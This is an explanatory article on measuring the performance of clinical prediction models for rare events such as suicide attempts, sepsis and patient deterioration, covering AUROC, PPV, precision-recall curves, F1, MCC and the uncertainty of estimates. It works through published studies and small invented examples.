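In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) compared models with the screening already used at an Indian Health Service site in the southwestern United States, using records for 16,835 adults, most of them American Indian. The better of two published models had an AUROC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit. Existing screening, which the researchers defined as a positive questionnaire, a recent diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or any recorded earlier attempt, had an AUROC of 0.66.

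Screening had a sensitivity of 37% and a number needed to evaluate of 39. With its threshold set to match that sensitivity, the model had a number needed to evaluate of 50. The confidence intervals overlap (30 to 52 for screening, 28 to 74 for the model), so this isn't good evidence that screening was better. But there is also no sign that the model, despite its much higher AUROC, required fewer evaluations per true case at that sensitivity.

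The model's advantage over screening is at other thresholds. Screening gives only a yes or a no, so its ROC curve has a single point between the corners, and staff can't adjust it to find more people. They can lower the model's threshold to find more, but this increases the number of evaluations per true alert, from 61 at a sensitivity of 50% to 123 at 70%.

In the same study, a model from the same research network had a higher AUROC for deaths by suicide, 0.86, but many more patients would have to be evaluated to find each case. Only 37 of the patients died by suicide, and at a sensitivity of 50% the number needed to evaluate was 1,440, compared with 61 for attempts. With so few deaths, the interval around 1,440 is wide, from 146 to 3,904.

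### When the test set has too many events

Some published PPVs for rare events are far higher than these, often because of how researchers chose the patients. In a case-control study, they include patients who had the event (cases) but only a sample of those who did not (controls), which raises the event rate, often to 50%.

If a study samples controls in a way that makes its event rate differ from the rate in practice, its ROC curve can still be accurate, provided that the controls are typical of all patients without the event. Its PPV will be wrong unless someone corrects it for the difference, because PPV depends on the event rate.

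Mitra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans*, matched each hospital discharge followed by suicide with five that were not. One of their models had a PPV of 81% among the 5% of discharges it scored highest, for suicide within 180 days. In reality, suicide followed about 0.05% of discharges, not one in six. The correction takes four steps:

1. Turn the sample PPV into odds: 0.812 / 0.188 = 4.32.
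2. Divide by the odds of an event in the sample, 1/5, to get the likelihood ratio: 21.6.
3. Multiply by the real odds, about 0.0005: 0.0108.
4. Turn the result back into a probability: 1.07%.

Mitra and colleagues report the same adjusted figure. The threshold that flagged 5% of their sample would flag only about 1.1% of all discharges, because it flags about 25% of discharges followed by suicide but 1.1% of the others, which make up nearly all real discharges. The correction is approximate here because they matched controls to cases by the type and date of discharge instead of drawing them at random, but the result is believable. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports a PPV of 1.6% over the same 180 days for the top 5% of patients, in data where suicides were as rare as the published figures imply (about 0.2%).

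Recalculating a study's PPV at a realistic event rate does not correct for controls who are unusually easy to tell from cases. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, the study listed as Cansel 2023 compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy controls, and had a PPV of 84%. At the 2.1% rate of self-harm used in the review, its likelihood ratio of 6.2 would give a PPV of about 12%. That ratio may itself be too high for a clinic where the other patients are also ill. Across the review, the pooled AUROC for self-harm was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. Easy comparisons probably explain part of the gap, though the studies also differed in other ways.

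Changing the mix of patients used for training causes a different problem, because it can greatly change the PPV and sensitivity at a fixed threshold while barely affecting the AUROC. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, trained models on Maryland hospital records with between 1 and 436 living controls per suicide, then tested every model on data with the full 436. They always flagged patients with a predicted risk above 50%. Going from 1 control per suicide to 436 in the training data raised the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.91, but it raised the PPV from 1.4% to 71% and lowered sensitivity from 79% to 14%.

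A model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events predicts much higher risks, so a fixed cut-off of 50% flags many more people. With the same likelihood ratio, even the 71% PPV would fall to about 13% in the general population, where Kitchen and colleagues put the suicide rate at about 1 in 7,143.

### When a low PPV is good enough

Some researchers reject suicide prediction because it produces so many false alerts. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. They argue that mental health services should instead try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

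Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that whether a PPV is too low depends on what staff will do about an alert. (Fazel helped to develop several risk calculators, including one for suicide after self-harm.) They cite *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, in which Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated how accurate a model must be for different responses to be worth their cost. At a specificity of 95%, safety planning with follow-up phone calls needed a PPV of only 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for suicide deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7% or 0.2%.

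For the cheaper response, those thresholds correspond to at most 125 evaluations per attempt and about 1,400 per death. The better model Haroz and colleagues tested would need 50 evaluations per attempt, which passes easily, and 1,440 per death, which is borderline. The comparison is rough because the patients and settings differ and the cost estimates depend on how well the calls and therapy work.

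The two sides disagree partly because they have different responses in mind. Spittal and colleagues object to using the models to allocate psychiatric admission or intensive case management, most of which would go to people who didn't need it. That objection is much weaker for a phone call. But if a response needs few resources, a hospital might offer it to everyone without using a model, as Nielssen and colleagues would prefer for good basic care. In the invented group, checking every patient would mean 100 checks per event, compared with 13 when staff check only flagged patients, but it would also find the 200 events that the model misses.

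Romero-Brufau and colleagues think a low PPV can be acceptable for ward alerts because deterioration is dangerous, delay makes it worse, and a brief assessment is often enough to dismiss a false alarm. That reasoning applies to the paediatric sepsis models only if the response to each alert is limited. If reassessing a child took five minutes, the 59 alerts needed to find one child with sepsis would take about five hours of staff time. Giving all 59 children full sepsis treatment would be much harder to justify, particularly as about 98% of the children who met the sepsis criteria survived. In the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?*, Alpern said that an alert should prompt staff to think again about monitoring or sending a child home, and "isn't about pushing a button and launching a full sepsis response".

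A hospital can also use two thresholds that trigger different responses. *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.96 in a population where about 1.4% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The lower "Aware" threshold flagged every sepsis case in the validation set and was meant only to make staff more watchful. The higher "Alert" threshold had a PPV of 14%, so about one in seven alerts was for a child with sepsis.

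## Precision-recall curves and the dispute over whether AUROC misleads

The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. When events are rare, many researchers recommend using this curve and the area under it (AUPRC) instead of the ROC curve and AUROC. Others think this advice rests on a misunderstanding of what the AUROC measures.

### Average precision for ten patients

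Take the ten ranked patients used earlier to draw an ROC curve, three of whom have the event:

E N E N N E N N N N

As the threshold falls, sensitivity rises only when it reaches an event, so those are the points that matter.

| Event reached | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Second | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 3/6 |

Average precision is the mean of the three PPVs, (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.72. The general definition multiplies each PPV by the increase in sensitivity at that point and adds up the results. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this definition.

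Average precision is a common way to estimate the AUPRC. Joining the points with straight lines works for ROC curves, but Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that it can give a very inaccurate AUPRC, because PPV does not change linearly as alerts are added. In their example, with 433 events and 56,164 non-events, the only known point between the ends of the curve has a sensitivity of 2% and a PPV of 100%. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, when the correct area is 0.031.

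### The baseline is the event rate

If each non-event in the list is replaced with ten copies that have the same score, each event still outranks the same share of non-events, so the AUROC is still 0.81 (170 of 210 pairs in the right order). But the second event now has ten non-events above it and the third has 30, so the PPVs at the three events are 1, 2/12 and 3/33. Average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.42.

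A model that assigns random scores has a PPV equal to the event rate at every threshold, so its precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height. In a large sample, its average precision is also the event rate. In a sample of ten with three events, random rankings have a mean average precision of about 0.45 instead of 0.30, because a single event ranked first by chance raises the score so much. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart-rhythm disorder, points out that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any event rate.

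For the invented deterioration model, with the same two bell curves as before, the figures are:

| Event rate | AUROC | Baseline | Average precision | Average precision / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.08 | about 80 |

The average precision of 0.32 and the AUROC of 0.93 describe the same ranking on different scales, so the lower number does not by itself indicate poor performance. Dividing average precision by its baseline does not make the rows comparable, because the ratio rises as the event gets rarer.

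### The argument that AUROC is too optimistic

Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" of performance when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the case at length, and it is still current: *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the AUROC potentially deceptive for the same reason. Laid out in steps, the argument usually runs like this:

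1. When events are rare, a large number of false alerts is still a small share of all the non-events, so the false positive rate stays low.
2. The ROC curve plots the false positive rate, so it looks the same however many false alerts come with each true one.
3. Users care about how many events the model finds and how many of its alerts are true.
4. The AUROC therefore makes the model look better than it is.
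5. The AUPRC is built from sensitivity and PPV, so it should replace the AUROC.

The first two steps are correct, and a simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrates them. They generated scores for 1,000 events with either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. The same point on the ROC curve corresponded to 500 true alerts in both datasets, but to 160 false alerts in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. PPV fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter, although the ROC curve did not change.

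The third step is reasonable for a ward pager, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. The AUROC describes how well the model ranks patients, and it is too optimistic only when read as a description of the model's alerts. Saito and Rehmsmeier come close to conceding this, since they blame the deception on "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". Van Calster and colleagues write more bluntly that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", though they agree that it isn't enough on its own.

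The last step needs a premise of its own, that the AUPRC weights a model's errors in the way its users would want.

### A dialysis model with an AUROC of 0.93

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, published in June 2026, describes a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will need dialysis. It was built from the records of 17,018 patients in Brazil, 9.5% of whom needed dialysis. The model's AUROC was 0.928, but it identified only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis. The paper concludes that a high AUROC can hide poor performance on the rarer outcome.

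That 37% comes from flagging patients only when their predicted risk was at least 50%. The paper also gives results at lower cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 54% |
| 30% | 56% | 48% |
| 10% | 84% | 40% |

At a cut-off of 10%, the same kind of model found 84% of the patients who needed dialysis, and two in five of its alerts were correct. So the ranking was as good as the AUROC suggested, and the problem was a threshold far too high for an event that happens to one patient in ten. Neither the AUROC nor average precision could have revealed this, because both average over every threshold.

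The paper also says that the precision-recall curve for dialysis approaches "the diagonal" and is therefore close to random. The diagonal is the baseline for an ROC curve. The baseline for this precision-recall curve is a flat line at 9.5%, and a PPV of 40% is more than four times that.

In another of its examples, training a model to predict death using far fewer survivors cut F1, a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity, from 0.721 to 0.345. The AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.809, which the paper calls a modest reduction. But the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%, so the AUROC did reflect the worse performance.

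Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, predicted deaths after heart valve replacement and found sensitivities below 7% with false positive rates below 1%. In their simulations, low sensitivity also occurred with AUROCs above 0.90. Their conclusion that studies should not rely mainly on the AUROC or accuracy is sound, but any model produces very low sensitivity and very few false positives when its threshold is high.

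### What changes when non-events are added

In simulations by Richardson and colleagues, the AUROC didn't depend on the event rate, but the AUPRC changed drastically between datasets with one event for every 1, 9 and 99 non-events. The AUROC ranked their three models in the same order each time. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline from the AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling so that chance scored 0 and a perfect model scored 1. None of these removed the effect of the event rate, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each model's curve.

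The AUROC stays the same only if the added non-events resemble the ones already there. Richardson and colleagues also tested adding non-events that differed from the existing ones, using real data on which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, the AUROC rose towards 1 and the AUPRC did not change.

The ten-patient list behaves in the same way. Adding 63 non-events at the very bottom gives 3 events and 70 non-events, the same numbers as in the list with ten copies of each:

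| List | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 3 events, 7 non-events | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Each non-event replaced by ten copies | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 63 easy non-events added at the bottom | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The critics' best point is that a hospital can raise its model's AUROC to 0.98 by including dozens of patients whom nobody would have worried about, without improving the alerts at the top of the list. Richardson and colleagues reply that the AUROC should rise, because the ranking task has become easier. That is correct, but a reader who sees only the 0.98 can't tell whether the model is excellent or the patients were easy to rank.

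### Which ranking mistakes each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found a way to write both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each event in turn, and write down the false positive rate and the share of all patients flagged. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − share of non-events × average of (false positive rate / share of patients flagged)

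For the ten patients, the false positive rates at the three events are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Subtracting their average, 4/21, from 1 gives the AUROC of 17/21, or 0.81. The shares of patients flagged are 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. Dividing each false positive rate by its share gives 0, 0.48 and 0.71, with an average of 0.40. Multiplying that average by 7/10 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.72 again.

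The AUPRC differs from the AUROC only in that it multiplies each false positive rate by the fixed share of non-events and divides it by the share of patients flagged. The same false positive rate therefore counts ten times as much at a threshold that flags 1% of patients as at one that flags 10%. As a result, the AUPRC puts most weight on the patients with the highest scores, whether or not events are rare.

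McDermott and colleagues then asked how much each area increases when a model fixes one mistake, meaning a non-event ranked immediately above an event. The ten-patient list has two mistakes, at places 2 and 3 and at places 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC by 1/21, or about 0.05. Average precision rises by 0.11 when the higher pair is swapped, but by only 0.03 for the lower pair.

Correcting the higher-ranked mistake adds more to average precision for any model whose PPV falls steadily as its threshold is lowered, as a useful model's generally does. According to their theorem, this correction always adds more to the AUPRC, but that isn't quite true of average precision. For example, if a list opens with ten non-events, then has ten events, one non-event and one last event, correcting the lower mistake adds more.

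McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUPRC and the AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the event is. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the highest-ranked cases will be used, such as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend the AUROC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. They also recommend it when missing an event is very harmful, because users will then choose a low threshold, and ranking mistakes among the highest scores won't affect who is missed.

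A hospital ward doesn't fit neatly into either case, because a missed cardiac arrest does serious harm but staff can answer only so many alerts. For the invented hospital group, both areas mostly describe thresholds that the group isn't using. More than half of the AUROC comes from false positive rates that the group would never accept, and about five-sixths of the average precision comes from thresholds that find fewer than half the events.

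### Groups with different event rates

The extra weight at the top of the list can also make the AUPRC unfair. A group of patients that has the event more often than another will usually supply most of the high scores, so improvements for that group count for more. McDermott and colleagues proved this for the case where the predicted risks are correct in the group with fewer events. As that group's event rate approaches zero, the single fix that most improves the AUPRC is almost certain to involve two patients from the other group.

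A simulation tested the idea on two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%. Each step made a small change to the ranking that improved either the overall AUROC or the overall AUPRC. Changes chosen to raise AUROC improved the ranking in both groups at a similar pace. Changes chosen to raise AUPRC favored the group with more events, and in a more realistic version of the test they made the ranking worse in the other group. However, each group had only 100 or 200 patients, so an event rate of 1% meant only one or two events.

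The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets and checked whether those with a higher overall AUPRC had larger gaps between sexes or racial groups. Results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates. As the difference in event rates grew, AUPRC more strongly favoured the group with the higher rate (rank correlation 0.905), but this finding rests on only eight comparisons.

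A hospital choosing between two versions of a model can guard against the problem by checking the results for each group separately. This check is worth doing whether the hospital uses the area under the precision-recall curve or AUROC, since an overall AUROC can also hide a group in which the model works badly.

### What is settled and what depends on the purpose

Much of the disagreement disappears when both curves come from the same patients. Davis and Goadrich proved that each point on the ROC curve then corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve, as long as the model finds at least one event. They also proved that if one model's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve isn't either. So two models can be ranked differently by the two areas only when their ROC curves cross.

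When the curves do cross, the disagreement can be huge. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 events and 2,000 non-events:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second model | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The first model ranks more than half of the events at the very top but ranks the rest poorly. It is much better for someone who can check only a dozen patients but may be worse for someone who must find nearly every event, and no theorem can establish which user's needs should take priority.

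Researchers can use the AUROC to compare rankings across hospitals with different event rates, and the AUPRC to compare models on the same patients when the highest-ranked patients matter most. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends either area only when users will act on a fixed number of patients but don't yet know that number. If they do know it, they can count how many of those patients have the event.

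The blanket claim that the AUPRC is better for rare events has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argued for precision-recall curves but never said that the area under one should replace the AUROC. The difference matters because someone reading a curve can look at the part that applies to their hospital, while the area averages that part with the rest of the curve.

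### Partial AUROC

If only low false positive rates are acceptable, one option is to measure the area under just that part of the ROC curve, called the partial AUROC. Dividing this area by the width of that part gives the average sensitivity there. The second model offered to the hospital group earlier had the same AUROC as the first, 0.93, but better results among its highest scores. Up to a false positive rate of 10%, the first model has an average sensitivity of 64% and the second has 73%. At an event rate of 1%, their average precisions are 0.32 and 0.55. The second model does better on both measures, but only average precision depends on the event rate.

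Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUROC for this reason, with the false positive rate limited to 10%. That limit can be much too loose. In their example, a researcher can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, so the false positive rate can be about 0.1% at most. A partial AUROC up to 10% would average over a range a hundred times wider.

Van Calster and colleagues object that no limit can be justified without considering the event rate. At 90% specificity, the invented model had a PPV of 47% at one event rate and 7.5% at another, so a hospital might accept that specificity in one setting and reject it in the other. They add that the partial area lacks the full area's simple meaning. The partial area is most useful for showing that two models differ at the top of the list, once someone has justified the limit.

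### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity at one threshold, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the invented model, F1 is 1,600 / 11,700, or 0.14. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so F1 depends on which outcome counts as the event. If the model were predicting who will stay well, the same results would give an F1 of 0.95.

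The F1 formula also counts a false alert and a missed event as equally bad, which is a strange assumption on a ward. If the hospital group chose the threshold with the highest F1, it would find only about 350 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate.

Some researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for events and the F1 for non-events. In the COVID-19 study, the dialysis model had a macro-F1 of 0.731 at cut-offs of both 30% and 10%, even though it found 56% of the dialysis patients at the 30% cut-off and 84% at the 10% cut-off.

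F1 also does not reliably balance PPV against sensitivity when used to compare models. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) cites earlier work showing that F1 sometimes ranks models exactly as PPV or sensitivity alone would.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for whether the model flagged each patient and one for whether the patient had the event. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. With TN for true negatives:

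MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The invented model has an MCC of 0.23. Unlike F1, the MCC uses all four kinds of result and stays the same if the two outcomes swap names, and some researchers consider it the most complete single summary of classification. But it still depends on the event rate. With sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% throughout:

| Event rate | F1 | MCC |
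|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that the MCC can also become unstable when events are extremely rare. Choosing the threshold that maximises the MCC would miss about two-thirds of the hospital group's events, much as maximising F1 would.

Van Calster and colleagues object more generally to both measures because a model with correct risks can score worse than one with incorrect risks. They found this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which had underestimated the risk of cancer in a new group of patients. When they corrected the risks and kept the 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, the model found more of the cancers, but F1 and the MCC both got worse.

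## How the number of events limits an AUROC estimate

A low event rate and a small number of events are different problems, although they often occur together. The invented hospital group has an event rate of 1%, but its 100,000 admissions include 1,000 events. A single hospital with the same event rate that tested the model on 2,000 admissions would see only about 20 events, and its AUROC estimate could easily be off by 0.05.

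A simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* averaged the AUROC over 100 samples of 1,000 patients at each event rate. The average fell only slightly, from 0.759 when half the patients had the event to 0.755 when 2.5% did, but its standard error rose from 0.001 to 0.005. Single samples vary ten times as much as an average of 100, so the AUROC from one study with 25 events would typically be off by about 0.05.

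### The standard error of an AUROC

The standard error is roughly how far a study's AUROC typically falls from the value that unlimited patients of the same kind would give. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* events and *n* non-events, Hanley and McNeil give this formula:

SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*m* × *n*) )

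Q₁ is the chance that two random events both score higher than one random non-event. Q₂ is the chance that one random event scores higher than two random non-events. Researchers can count both from their data, or use approximations that need only the AUROC:

Q₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

For an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and *A*² is 0.7225. With 20 events and 1,980 non-events:

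SE = √( [0.1275 + 19 × 0.0166 + 1,979 × 0.0586] / 39,600 ) = 0.054

| Events | Non-events | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.062 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 198,000 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.008 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

Adding 196,020 non-events to the second study makes almost no difference to the precision of its AUROC estimate. The AUROC is the average, over all events, of the share of non-events that score below each event. In the earlier list of ten patients, extra non-events would make each share more exact, but there would still be only three shares to average, one for each event.

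With unlimited non-events, the standard error formula reduces to √((Q₂ − *A*²) / *m*), which is 0.242 / √*m* for an AUROC of 0.85. For 20 events that is 0.054, so 1,980 non-events already bring the standard error very close to its limit. Halving it would take four times as many events.

The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores' distributions have a particular shape. Hanley and McNeil chose it partly because it gave slightly larger standard errors than bell curves did. The gap is wider when non-events vastly outnumber events. With two bell curves of equal width, the standard error for 20 events would be about 0.042 instead of 0.054. Software can also estimate the standard error directly from the scores. Stata's *roctab* command does this by default, using a method by DeLong and colleagues, but the estimate is rough with 20 events.

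The formula also assumes that each event comes from a different patient. If a model scores patients every 15 minutes, counting every score before one cardiac arrest as a separate event makes the standard error much too small.

Many studies report an AUROC without a standard error or confidence interval. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* includes six external validations of models that predict leaks after stomach cancer surgery, and none reported a standard error. The reviewers estimated standard errors from 0.023 to 0.081, the largest of which gives a 95% interval about 0.32 wide. In *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*, 14 of 30 studies externally validated a model, but only four of them gave a 95% interval for the AUROC.

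### Does the event rate matter by itself?

Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, designed a simulation to study how the number of events affects AUROC estimates. They started with real records from 3,081,420 people, each with one outpatient mental health visit and 149 predictors. Fatal or nonfatal self-harm occurred within 90 days after 0.92% of the visits.

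The researchers repeatedly drew patients from these records and generated new outcomes for them using models fitted to the real data. They set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84% and varied the number of patients from 5,000 to 1 million. On each dataset they trained an ordinary logistic regression, a ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees). They estimated each model's AUROC by cross-validation, then found its true AUROC using 1.6 million separate simulated patients. They ran every combination 2,500 times.

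Some combinations of sample size and event rate give the same number of events. For example, 50,000 patients at 0.92% and 100,000 at 0.46% both give about 460. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compared such pairs on coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. Coverage was not systematically worse at the lower event rate.

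In the later simulation, too, the number of events determined how well the AUROC estimate behaved:

- **Bias**, the average error, was effectively zero by 1,837 events. The version published in 2026 gives a rounder figure of 1,000. The preprint's dataset sizes jump from about 919 events to 1,837, so neither number is a sharp cut-off.
- **Variance** fell as events increased. Minus's intervals averaged about 0.04 wide with 460 events, 0.03 with 919 and 0.02 with 1,837. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives almost the same widths for an AUROC of 0.84.
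- **Coverage** of the standard large-sample intervals was too low when events were few, and reached about 95% by 1,837 events.

Having few events also made some of the models worse. Logistic regression with 149 predictors had a true AUROC of 0.53 when it was trained on 5,000 patients at the lowest event rate, or about 23 events, compared with 0.86 when it was trained on 1 million patients. Ridge regression's true AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 with the smaller sample.

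The figure of 1,000 events is therefore not a general minimum, because it comes from one set of predictors of fixed strength and from models trained and tested on the same data by cross-validation. An external validation tests a finished model, so no training step can cause this bias, and the main limit on the estimate is its standard error.

Minus and colleagues found that estimates of sensitivity also depended on the number of events, while estimates of specificity depended on the number of non-events. This is because sensitivity is calculated only from events and specificity only from non-events. If a model flags 16 of 20 events, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. If it leaves 90% of 1,980 non-events unflagged, the 95% interval for specificity extends only about 1.3 percentage points either side. A study of a rare event can therefore measure the false alarm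 rate precisely but give a poor estimate of how many events the model misses. Estimates of PPV and accuracy depended on the event rate as well as the amount of data.

### Cross-validation with a few events in each fold

In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into ten groups, or folds. They train the model on nine folds, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. The average of the ten AUROCs is the cross-validated estimate.

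With 23 events split across ten folds, each fold has 2.3 events on average. If the split is random, the chance that a particular fold has none is about 0.9²³, or 9%, and AUROC can't be calculated for a fold without events. Minus skipped these folds and averaged the rest, but described this as undesirable because it leaves fewer models in the average.

Researchers can avoid most empty folds with a stratified split, which spreads the events evenly across the folds. In the thesis, this made little difference except in the smallest datasets. Repeating the procedure ten times with different splits gave a small but consistent improvement, which had practically disappeared by about 92 events. Neither method adds events, and in many of the runs with fewer than 200 events, the cross-validated AUROC was more than 0.1 from the true value. The worst runs were probably those with the fewest events, since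 the typical error was about 0.03 or less by 184 events.

Real studies show the same instability. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* used a baseline survey of 82 psychiatric inpatients to predict suicidal behaviour soon after discharge. The mean cross-validated AUROC was 0.71, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model*, a model of suicide attempts in the general population had a median AUROC of 0.80 over 100 cross-validations, with results from 0.64 to 0.92.

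These ranges show how much the result depends on how the data are split. They are not confidence intervals, because every split uses the same few people who had the event, whereas a new sample would contain different people.

### Comparing groups of patients

Checking whether a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, such as men and women, takes many more events than estimating an overall AUROC, because both groups' estimates are uncertain and the difference between them may be small.

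Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 176 events and 176 non-events in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true AUROCs are 0.825 and 0.900. Under their formula, even unlimited non-events would reduce the requirement only to about 135 events per group, or 13,500 admissions per group at an event rate of 1%.

Suppose 5% of admissions in the invented group are patients with kidney disease, and they deteriorate at the same 1% rate. There are 5,000 of them but only 50 events. If the AUROC for these patients is also 0.93, its 95% interval is about 0.88 to 0.98. A finding of "no significant difference" between them and everyone else is then weak evidence that the model works equally well for both.

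*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for a model of suicidal behaviour, based on almost exactly this many events (52 among 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis). By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.85. The results at high thresholds are even less certain. At a specificity of 99%, the model flagged 76 people, one of them correctly, so one more true positive would have doubled the sensitivity and almost doubled the PPV.

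### The same model in different places

A larger study reduces sampling error, but the true AUROC can differ between hospitals. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) attribute this to differences in patients and measurements, and to changes in both over time.

*Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models for cardiovascular disease to estimate how much a model's true AUROC varies between settings. The variance among a model's published AUROCs is the sum of sampling error and this real variation. The researchers used each study's standard error to account for sampling error, then estimated the variation that remained. They wrote the standard deviation of the true AUROCs as τ (tau).

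τ is hard to estimate for a single model because half of the 469 models had only one external validation. With so few validations, standard methods often estimate τ as zero, which amounts to assuming that the model performs equally well everywhere. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore estimated the distribution of τ across all the models and found an average of 0.055. Even if τ is 0.05, a model's AUROC in a new setting could be 0.1 higher or lower than its average, however many validations it has already had.

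The preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) gives the example of CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with certain heart conditions. Its first external validation found an AUROC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the pooled AUROC was 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), with an interval entirely below the first. The first interval accounted only for sampling error, not for differences between hospitals.

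Readers need a prediction interval, which gives the likely range of the true AUROC in a new setting. The interval for CRUSADE ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89. Reviews often report I² instead, but as *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* points out, I² is the proportion of the variation that comes from real differences and doesn't show how far apart the AUROCs are likely to be.

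Adding the two variances shows what a bigger study can achieve. The table below assumes an AUROC of 0.85, an event rate of 1% and a τ of 0.055:

| Events in the study | 95% margin where the study took place | 95% margin at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.11 | ±0.15 |
| 100 | ±0.05 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | ±0.015 | ±0.11 |

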